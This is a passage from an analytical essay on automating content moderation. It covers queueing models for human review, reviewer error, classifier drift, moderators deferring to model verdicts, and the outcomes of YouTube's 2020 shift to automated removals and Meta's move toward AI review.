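β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

The left side is what a review could save, and the right side represents the delay that one more post causes to others. The factor β = 1/√(K × ℓmax) balances the two, where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest viewing time. With four types and a longest viewing time of 10,000 periods, β is 1/200. A post of the type above can join the queue when at most 20 posts of that type are waiting. For a type that is 95% harmful, r is 0.05 and a post can join only when at most two are waiting.

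Fixed thresholds can't adapt to a sudden flood of posts or a shortage of reviewers. They can also pick the wrong posts for review. If every post of some type is very slightly harmful, the type is borderline, but a review would hardly change anything. A review helps far more with a type that mixes serious threats and jokes.

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, which is its average loss per period minus that of an ideal planner who has the same reviewers but knows how harmful each type tends to be. In the worst case, the regret of leaving everything to the system grows in proportion to ℓmax. The same is true of sending everything to people, because the queue gets so long that posts lose their audience before anyone judges them. The regret of the queue rule grows only as √(K × ℓmax). If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the regret of the two simple policies can become 100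 times as large, while the bound for the queue rule becomes only 10 times as large. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed rule of this general kind can have a worst-case regret below √ℓmax / 6.

These results assume that the harmfulness of each type is known. When the system has to learn it from reviews, the obvious method is to add a bonus for uncertainty, as Meta does. Lykouris and Weng construct a case where that fails. Half of the texts on a platform are harmful, and so are 95% of the videos, but videos attract viewers for only 1/96 as long. The texts arrive first and fill their queue. Reviewers always take a post from the longer queue, and the possible gain from reviewing one short-lived video is so small, even with the bonus, that the video queue never becomes the longer one. Over T periods, the chance that reviewers never see a video is at least 1 − 2/T. The system then gets no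 data about videos and leaves them all up.

Each choice was reasonable, because reviewing the next text prevented more harm than reviewing the next video. But the rule didn't account for how a label on one video improves the decisions about every later video.

Their solution is a second queue, which holds at most one post and which reviewers always serve first. A post can enter it if the system still can't tell whether its type does more harm than good. More exactly, the system calculates a range for the type's average harm,

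average so far ± σ × √(8 ln t / n)

where n is the number of reviewed posts of that type and t is the current period. The post qualifies if the range extends far enough on both sides of zero. For the videos, roughly a hundred reviews would settle the question. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, the regret is then at most of the order of:

√(K × ℓmax) + K × ℓmax / √T

The first term comes from the shortage of reviewers and never goes away. The second comes from the system having to learn, and it shrinks to a tenth of its size once the platform has run for 100 times as long.

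In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the version with only a bonus reviewed no videos, while the one with the second queue soon learned that most were harmful. How much this matters depends on how long videos stay in view. If they disappear from view very quickly, the mistakes do little harm, and if they stay nearly as long as texts, the bonus alone gets them reviewed.

Lykouris and Weng regard Meta's method as similar to the one that fails, but this doesn't show that Meta's system ignores whole kinds of content. They describe their own model as stylised, and Meta's risk models start with labels from earlier reviews. Lykouris and Weng's second queue, which is meant for learning, also has a weakness. The texts in the simulation are half harmful and half harmless, so their average harm is zero, and narrowing the range enough to keep them out would take well over a million reviews. Such content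 could take up much of the queue.

### If the reviewers are wrong

Both systems assume that a reviewer's decision is correct. Lykouris and Weng state this assumption and leave imperfect reviewers to later research. As with mistakes in the log, the assumption matters most when reviewers make the same mistake.

Reviewers' random mistakes mostly slow the learning. If they misjudge 8% of the videos this way, the average harm appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.90. The system reaches the same verdict but needs about 40% more reviews.

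Exploration can fail completely when most reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose that only one reviewer in five knows what the coded phrase means. Reviewers then remove 14 of the 70 abusive posts in each week's random sample, and the score after the first week is 24/300, or 0.08. The score rises slowly after that but can never exceed 0.14, the share of sampled posts that reviewers remove. That is below the review band, so the platform could sample for years without ever routinely sending posts with the phrase to reviewers. As with the dialect posts, a larger sample would not help, but reviewers from the community where the phrase arose might.

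Reviewers' reliability can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's judgments of abusive language shift from one labelling session to the next. It tests systems on tweets with simulated reviewers whose accuracy declines steadily, rises and then falls with fatigue, or improves with practice. In each case the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier at some times and less accurate at others. A system that assumes perfect reviewers would escalate the same posts even as their accuracy changed. The accuracy curves are invented, so they don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

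### Drift

Even a log with correct labels for every kind of post goes out of date because of drift, which is any change in content, language or rules that makes past decisions a worse guide to new ones. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, lists new slang, evasion and shifting norms among the causes. It reports that accuracy drops especially sharply when an event suddenly changes how people talk.

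Evasion makes the problem of selective labels worse. People whose posts keep getting removed try other wordings until one stays up, and then others copy it. Violations therefore collect among the posts that the system passes confidently, which nobody reviews. Rule changes also cause drift. Retraining only on decisions made since a change risks what *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) calls catastrophic forgetting, where a model that adapts to new policies and threats can lose what it had learned about older ones.

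The size of the decline in accuracy is less certain than the literature suggests. *HALTT* (2026) says that studies consistently find sharp drops when hate-speech classifiers judge text written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most became worse at detecting hateful posts but better at recognising harmless ones. For GPT-4o, the best of them, the F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

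Most of that fall probably has nothing to do with changing language. When hateful posts become rarer, precision falls, and F1 with it, even if the model treats every post as before. One of the tested models labelled every post harmless, so its scores reveal the mix of posts in each year. From that, the other models' error rates can be worked out approximately:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
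| GPT-4o: F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o: hateful posts found | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-4o: harmless posts flagged | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o found the same share of hateful posts in both years and raised somewhat more false alarms. For mT0-large, the model that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the decline, neither rate changed by more than a percentage point. These rates are not in the paper, and the method leaves out posts on which a model gave no usable answer. The posts also date from before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the test couldn't show how a model's performance changes after release.

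Their other experiment is better evidence that new words cause errors. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that meant the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Google's Perspective on 2.9%. The mix of posts can't explain these changes, because each altered sentence was compared with its original. Newer models may well do better.

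The steepest decline comes from outside moderation. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract engagement. Over 52 weeks without retraining, its ranking score fell from 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Retraining every quarter kept the score much more stable. A moderation system could decline in the same way, though perhaps more slowly, because what counts as abuse may change less quickly than what attracts engagement.

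*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an update can restore a model's ability to detect toxic comments. A model trained on earlier comments from the Civil Comments collection found 84.5% of the toxic ones in a later period, and 87.8% after a small update on carefully chosen recent examples. On DynaHate, a collection that people and models built together to expose classifiers' weaknesses, the same kind of update raised the figure from 71.1% to 85.2%. Ordinary change over time seems to have lowered this model's detection rate only a little, while difficult examples lowered it a lot. DynaHate is a separate collection, not a later sample of Civil Comments, so part of its gap may come from differences in source and labelling.

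Neither Meta's system nor Lykouris and Weng's handles all of this. Lykouris and Weng assume that each type of post always stays equally harmful, so they average all its reviews together. If reviewers had found 1,000 posts with a phrase harmless before it became a code, it would take more than 1,000 harmful ones for the system to judge the phrase harmful. Meta's system avoids this by giving older reviews less weight, but it covers only flagged posts. A platform could combine the two, with a review queue for informative posts, less weight on older labels, and human review of a small random sample of everything the models pass.

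The system could also monitor for signs of drift and explore more when they appear. Xin and colleagues compare each new batch of comments with an older one on five measures: the overall wording, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. An alarm on any of these triggers an update.

The coded phrase would not trigger most of these alarms. It appears in 10,000 of 7 million weekly posts, or 0.14%, which hardly affects the overall wording. The model's uncertainty and predicted toxicity don't rise, because it confidently gives these posts low scores. Counting missed comments would reveal the problem, but this requires labels on posts the system left up. Xin and colleagues had such labels because their test collections were already labelled. For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement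 between models or lists of risky words. A list can't include a code that nobody at the platform has heard of, and a delayed review helps only if some of those posts eventually reach a reviewer.

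## Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Random samples, exploration queues and escalation all depend on reviewers who judge well, and the handover changes their work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary mix. The operators then have to do the hardest parts of the job with less practice and less idea of what is going on than when they ran everything by hand.

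A moderation system likewise leaves people the escalated posts. The comparison isn't exact, because the operators Bainbridge described spent much of their time watching a machine, while the reviewers on the platform with a million posts a day still judge 50,000 of them.

### Losing touch with ordinary posts

Bainbridge argues that people can quickly recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need a sense of its current state, so operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

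Moderators need to know how people on the platform normally talk. A moderator who reads a gaming forum all day learns that its members call each other idiots fondly. Once the model settles those comments, she sees only the few that it scored near the middle, and she may mistake a common joke for an unusual attack. Moderators hired after the handover may never learn how members normally talk. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants, which seemed to rely on skills that operators had learned while running them manually.

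Some of this argument concerns physical skills, such as timing, that moderators don't need. Bainbridge also notes that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. By that reasoning, moderators should stay good at the kinds of dispute they see daily and lose skill where automation is nearly complete. If a spam model failed and people had to review spam again, few of them would have judged any in years.

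Researchers would have to follow the same moderators for months to measure such a loss. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) simulated Reddit's queue of reported posts in *Modeling the Modqueue*, partly because observing the real one would require tracking software that many volunteer moderators might not accept.

### Deferring to the model's verdict

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may simply accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 paid online annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York, mostly about vaccines and the pandemic. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them, and 81% to 87% when they saw them as suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions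 made annotators more confident but not faster.

Many of these excerpts had several plausible answers, so the change doesn't prove that the annotators got worse. Two experiments on questions with known answers come closer to showing that. Both covered cases where the model was unsure, as it is with most escalated posts.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check facts in chatbot answers. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised this to 73.3%. Seeing its reasoning and verdict as well produced no clear overall gain, because people did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong.

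In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. They saw a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People and model together were right 38.3% of the time, hardly more than the model alone (37.7%).

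All three experiments used members of the public. Professional moderators know their rules better and may resist bad advice more often, but practice doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had become considerably more accurate, the evidence no longer helped. The full display, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were alone. This makes sense, since the better a reviewer is, the more she loses by deferring to a model that is weaker on the case in front of her.

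One experiment did use working moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) gave 25 Snapchat moderators 2,400 posts to judge and found that structured explanations of why a post might break the rules made them faster. The added speed is useful if the explanations helped them find the relevant words sooner, but less so if they stopped checking, and measuring speed alone can't show which happened.

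Advice can also correct people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 participants to judge real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Participants who worked alone tended to favour the merchant, who usually had more power. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated weakened four such biases and removed one, but introduced one and strengthened another. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, based on judgments by real moderators, so the experiment shows the effect of good advice labelled as AI-generated. A model that shares the reviewers' bias would presumably make that bias worse.

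### Agreement without accuracy

Deference also distorts the labels that train the next version of the model. Suppose, as on the earlier platform, that the model would be wrong about 30% of the 50,000 escalated posts, and that reviewers who judge for themselves are wrong about 8%, independently of the model's mistakes. Now suppose that they accept the model's verdict without thinking in some share of cases:

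| Verdicts accepted without thought | Agreement with the model | Reviewers' errors | Model's 15,000 mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4,000 | 13,800 |
| Half | 83% | 9,500 | 6,900 |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 13,900 | 1,380 |

The model is right about 70% of these posts in every row. A manager who judged the model by how often reviewers agree with it would think it had become nearly perfect, even though the reviewers were making more than three times as many mistakes as before.

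Schroeder and colleagues observed this kind of inflation. They scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of majority decisions by annotators. The average F1 was 0.47 when the annotators had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed the findings about what people had said. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw the suggestions found 19.

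Keeping the model's own decisions out of the training data, as suggested earlier, doesn't solve this problem, because a model verdict that a reviewer approved without proper review is logged as a human label and isn't filtered out. Collecting more opinions may not help either. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38% when they were shown suggestions, so a platform that looked for disagreement would have found less of it.

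### When the mix of cases changes

How people judge a case also depends on what else they have been seeing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images, as airport staff do with luggage. In one test, half of the images contained a target object, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. Volunteers missed 11% of the common kind and 52% of a kind that appeared in 1% of images.

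*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite. The researchers showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. Warning them, telling them to be consistent and paying them for consistency didn't prevent the shift. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. In another study, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. Once clearly unethical proposals had become rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

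Feedback explains part of the difference. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but not measurably worse at telling targets from other things. The average effect may be exaggerated, since the smaller studies reported the largest shifts. The reluctance was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In tasks like judging the dots, the concept widens when people get no feedback.

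Judging a single comment is more like judging a dot, while checking an hour of video for a few seconds of abuse is more like searching luggage. Moderators often learn of a mistake only much later, if at all, so their standards may drift uncorrected. It is hard to predict whether they would become stricter or more lenient. The system removes the worst posts from their queue, which could make mild insults look worse, but it also removes the harmless ones, which could make the same insults look better. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, but the professionals were radiologists and airport security staff, not moderators.

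The effect of rarity is easier to apply, and it partly favours the handover. If the platform escalates posts that score between 0.2 and 0.8, and the scores are accurate, at least a fifth of the posts reviewers see break a rule, compared with perhaps 0.4% of all posts. Doctors seem to benefit from a similar change. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. According to the summary in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

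A queue full of violations can still contain very few of a particular kind, though, such as coded threats among hundreds of ordinary insults. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed half of the items that were rare in this way. Nearly everything in a random audit sample is harmless. If auditors had the same 30% miss rate as the readers in the clinic, they would find 28 of the 40 violations in a sample of 10,000 posts, and the system would look better than it is.

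### Strain and relief

Without easy cases, the same number of decisions takes much longer. Suppose a reviewer used to judge 100 easy posts at one minute each and 30 hard ones at ten minutes each, for a total of 400 minutes. If she now gets only hard posts, she can judge 40 in the same time. If her manager keeps the old target of 130, she has about three minutes for each post that needs ten, and the obvious way to keep up is to accept the model's verdict.

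The work may also become more upsetting for each reviewer even if it harms fewer people overall. Suppose that 1,000 reviewers each saw 13 distressing posts a day, and that after the handover 200 reviewers each see 30. The daily total falls from 13,000 to 6,000, but each remaining reviewer sees more than twice as many as before.

There is a good case that automation instead helps reviewers by removing known violent images and repeated copies of the same spam. Less monotony may improve their attention as well as their health. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which the target appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of moderators, a queue without long runs of harmless posts should keep them more alert.

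Experiments on images also suggest that reducing exposure is worthwhile. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which blurred or grey images were less upsetting for moderators without making them less accurate, then tests a similar approach with text. Eighty people moderated comments for an invented news site, some with software that hid which group a comment targeted or softened the insults. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every condition. The software didn't measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotion, although participants said in interviews that it had protected them. The experiment was a single short session, so it can't show what the software would do over months.

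The relief therefore depends on which content the system handles. Graphic images are often clear violations that the system can remove alone, while hateful text more often needs a person. Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 transparency report, in which people had to handle 99.75% of the more than two million hateful posts that the company removed. Reviewers left with such posts may see fewer graphic images but more abuse.

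*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that viewing moderators mainly as victims encouraged platforms to automate their work instead of improving working conditions or making better use of moderators' expertise. It also warns that wrongly flagged posts can add to the workload and lead to burnout. These points don't refute the case for automation, but a platform can't assume that its reviewers are better off just because automation has removed posts from their queue. It would have to measure their health before and after automating the work.

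### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy for deference to the model is blind review, in which reviewers decide before seeing its verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI. A platform can still show reviewers the conversation, the relevant rule and similar past cases. Jain and colleagues' most successful display similarly showed evidence without a verdict. Past cases should probably appear without their labels, because reviewers could treat those as a verdict too.

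Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers gives up the benefits of good advice, such as the weaker biases reported in *Power Echoes*. As a compromise, the platform can show the reviewer the verdict after her first decision and let her revise that decision. It should then record both decisions and measure the model only against the first. It should also mix in posts the model was sure about, because if the queue contains only posts the model was unsure about, reviewers can infer something about its opinion before they see the verdict.

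Such posts also restore some contact with ordinary material. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. For moderators, this could mean reviewing an unfiltered sample of posts for half an hour a day. The argument is sensible, but it is based on how skills fade in other jobs.

The evidence is better for seeded cases, which are cases with known answers that managers slip into the queue. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 screens that counted toward the results. Adding 50 screens with known answers, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the rare Ts without noticeably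 more false alarms. It worked equally well whether the extra screens came in one block or were scattered through the session.

In a further experiment with two targets, the extra screens helped mainly with the target they showed most often. Seeded insults may therefore do little to help reviewers notice threats or new codes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. In moderation, false alarms would be wrongful removals, so the seeds should include harmless posts that look bad.

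Managers can also use seeded cases to measure each reviewer's accuracy. If 5% of a reviewer's 40 daily posts are seeded, the reviewer judges two seeded cases a day, or about 40 a month. That is enough to notice someone who is wrong half the time, but not to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 12%. Managers should be careful about planting false model verdicts to catch reviewers who defer to the model. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine when its failures are artificially increased, and reviewers who ignore all of the model's verdicts lose the benefit of the correct ones.

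The evidence for second opinions is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the misses caused by targets being rare, and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so seeded cases aren't a proven replacement for a second reader. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, because reviewers can defer to a colleague just as they can to a model.

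Reviewers need more time per case to read the surrounding conversation, but extra time may not be enough. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the measures that failed to eliminate misses of rare targets. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent longer on each excerpt when they had suggestions, partly because they had an extra question to answer, but they still adopted most of the suggestions. A platform should base its targets for review speed on the difficulty of the queue, then check whether the extra time changes any decisions.

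The evidence for rotation is weaker. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which plant operators with more varied work felt a greater sense of achievement, but the finding was only a correlation. Moving reviewers between hard cases, ordinary samples and work on the rules would at least limit how long anyone spends on the most upsetting material. Breaks alone are less certain to help. Park and colleagues cite one experiment in which pleasant videos during breaks improved people's mood, and another, using abusive text, in which relaxing images had no effect.

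### Languages with one reviewer

Second opinions and rotation both need colleagues, and a reviewer in a smaller language may have none once the system takes over the easy cases. If a language has 1,000 posts a day and each reviewer can judge 130, the platform would need about eight reviewers to judge them all. If the system escalates only 5%, 50 posts are left, which is little more than one person's work even if a reviewer can judge only 40 hard posts a day.

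When a language has only one reviewer and she is ill, its cases wait or go to someone who doesn't know the language well. If she misreads a dialect, nobody corrects her, and her mistaken decisions become the model's main source of new labels. Blind review keeps the model's errors from influencing her, but it doesn't catch her own. A platform that ranks languages by workload would also see little reason to hire a second reviewer.

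The platform could instead escalate a larger share of posts in small languages. In this example, raising the share from 5% to 15% would add 100 reviews a day, or 0.2% of the 50,000 it already does. Many of the added posts would be fairly ordinary, which would give the reviewers a better sense of how people normally talk and give the model more examples to learn from. There would also be enough work for at least two reviewers, who could check each other's decisions.

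## What happened when platforms handed decisions over

Much of the evidence so far comes from experiments, simulations and mathematical models. Platforms have also handed real decisions over to automated systems, and YouTube did so abruptly enough in 2020 that the effects appear in its quarterly figures.

### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and people checked most of the flags before the company acted. In March 2020, YouTube announced that the software would start to remove some videos without human review, because fewer people would be working in its offices. It warned that some harmless videos would come down and that appeals would take longer. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* acknowledged that the software was not always as accurate as reviewers.

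YouTube still had to decide how much to remove. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could act only on what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online, or it could let the software remove more content that might break the rules. It chose the second and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals of suspected violations in those areas more than tripled.

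The table below shows the results for the whole site. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the removals and reinstatements, and MyJoyOnline gives the exact numbers of appeals. The last three rows are calculated from these figures.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | about 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
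| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14.1 |

People were hardly more likely to appeal than before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. YouTube received about 160,000 more appeals than in the previous quarter and reinstated about 120,000 more videos. If the usual removals still led to the usual number of appeals and reinstatements, about three in four of the additional appeals succeeded, a higher rate than for appeals overall.

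The number of wrongful removals is much harder to work out. If the reinstatements were correct, it was at least about 161,000, or 1.4% of removals. Applying the 50% success rate of appeals to all removals would give 5.7 million, which is probably too high because people who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal.

The lower figure is probably much too low. YouTube did not issue strikes, which can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation. This protected creators from some of the software's mistakes, but it also gave them less reason to contest a removal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, so many creators lost little or no audience.

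YouTube's description of its normal routine gives another reason to suspect a higher number. In an ordinary quarter, reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. In the spring of 2020, the company left some flagged videos up but removed many that nobody had checked. The *Financial Times*, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), wrote that a significant proportion of the removed videos broke no rules.

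### What YouTube's figures leave open

YouTube removed a human check and, in some areas, began at the same time to take down videos on weaker evidence. A platform that automated its decisions but kept its old standard of evidence might have made far fewer mistakes. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the software could have been, but a good example of what happens when a platform prefers wrongful removals to missed violations and has few people to catch the mistakes.

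The size of the increase also depends on which quarter it is measured from. YouTube said that removals had more than doubled from the previous quarter, but the published counts give a factor of about 1.9. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that the company removed 8,988,500 videos in the same quarter of 2019, and the increase from that count was only 27%. Removals then fell to 5.9 million by the last quarter of 2019. Because they varied this much before the pandemic, some of the rise in 2020 may have had nothing to do with the absent reviewers.

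One popular statistic, the share of removed videos that software flagged first, barely changed during the handover. It was about 90% in the last quarter of 2019 (nearly 5.3 million of 5.9 million videos) and 95% in the second quarter of 2020. A video that software flags may still go to a person for the decision, although Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* took the 2019 figure to mean that nobody had been involved in those removals. The share flagged by software could therefore rise by only five percentage points while the share removed without a human decision rose enormously.

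It is also unclear whether broader automated enforcement caught violations sooner. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to the published data, 64.7% of automatically flagged videos removed in late 2019 came down before anyone had watched them. Based on the 2020 figures, the equivalent share was at most about 44%, even assuming that software had flagged every video removed unwatched. The software may have removed older videos that already had a few views, such as the dares and challenges that YouTube took down under its child-safety rules. Faster decisions on new uploads don't necessarily increase the share of all removals that happen before the first view.

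The removal figures omit some of the effects. YouTube warned in March that unreviewed videos might not appear in search results, on the homepage or in recommendations. A video that stayed online but lost most of its audience this way would not be counted as a removal, and its creator would have no removal to appeal.

### Bringing people back

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back to work. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the machines couldn't be as precise as people, and that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that he considered people especially important for judging hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube had previously said it had about 10,000 reviewers in total, but did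 not say how many it had sent home or brought back.

Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements for a later quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 50% in the spring of 2020 to 15%, partly because people appealed more often, about 5 times per 100 removals instead of 3. The drop therefore can't all be attributed to more careful moderation. Reinstatements per 1,000 removals fell by less, from 14.1 to 7.6, and ended slightly above the level before the handover.

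YouTube's rules and software changed between these periods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the returning reviewers. YouTube has also revised some of its counts. In June 2020 it corrected its appeals data, which had included appeals against other actions such as age restrictions. In 2024 it lowered its count of reinstatements for one quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 and attributed the error to software bugs.

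YouTube published enough for outsiders to see that something had gone wrong, and within about six months it was bringing human reviewers back. It could do so because it had meant the change to be temporary and had kept the workforce it needed.

### Meta begins with the review queue

Meta has been slower to start handing decisions over, and it intends the change to last. In spring 2025 the company wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. TechRound adds that the models were taking posts out of the review queue when they were highly confident the posts were harmless.

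Clearing the queue this way lets the system decide to leave posts up. Its typical error is to miss a violation, and the person who wrote the post won't appeal that. Someone who looked only at appeals and reinstatements, as one can with YouTube, would not see these errors, however many there were.

Meta publishes estimates of how much of what people view breaks its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%. Meta had recently changed its rules, and it attributed part of the increase in violent content to adjustments meant to reduce wrongful removals. Either of these changes, or the language models, could have moved the figures by a hundredth of a percentage point.

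In March 2026, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. These vendors included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta considered the systems especially suitable for repetitive review of graphic content and for areas where people keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

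The first choice is easy to defend because it spares reviewers some of the worst material. The second is riskier because drug sellers keep adopting new code words, and the people who would have noticed them may no longer be reading the posts. Meta says the new systems adapt rapidly to regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emojis, and that they work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, where the company previously covered about 80 languages. But a system that can process a language may still moderate it poorly, especially if few reviewers of that language are available to check the results.

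### Cuts to Meta's staff

Two months after the announcement, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles. A Reuters investigation published in August showed that executives had considered a plan called Project OT, which could have shrunk some teams by as much as 60% as AI agents took over their daily work. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cancelled preparations for a second round of cuts hours before the first began.

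According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta told Reuters that the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams and refused to say which, so it should not be read as a cut to moderation. Because the figure of 8,000 covers Meta's own employees in every kind of job and leaves out reviewers who work for contractors, it doesn't measure lost moderators either.

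Reuters also found that the AI agents' software work had disappointed the company. Code changes to internal platforms rose by 220% over a year, but changes that reached users as features rose by only 36%, and major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. These numbers are weak evidence of how accurate Meta's moderation is, because writing software is a different task from judging posts. But they make it harder to assume that the company cuts jobs only after confirming that a replacement works.

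### Half of the human review requests

The *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company hoped to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Several other outlets summarised the report, including heise online in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

The figure covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to people. Meta had automated most moderation decisions long before. In December 2021, people judged over 2 million items a day. If the volume of human review had otherwise stayed the same, the models would now be deciding about half of those, or a million a day. These cases are also likely to be harder than average, because they were too difficult or important for the older systems to settle alone or had reached people through user reports.

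The summaries differ on how fast this happened. The Decoder says that Meta replaced the requests in 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* says that it did so "this year", meaning 2026. If the second is right, Meta automated half of its human review within months of announcing a transition that was supposed to take years. Even if the 2025 date is right, a target of more than 90% for some types of content by December implies a much faster transition than most readers of the March announcement would have expected. Those types may be exceptions, though, and the rest may take as long as Meta said.

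The *Financial Times* reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies that saving money is the purpose and cites better quality.

According to heise online, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These decisions are attractive training data because somebody has looked at each case a second time. But the labels are selective, because appeals against removals include neither violations the system left up nor mistakes nobody contested. If people eventually stop deciding appeals, this source of new human labels will also disappear.

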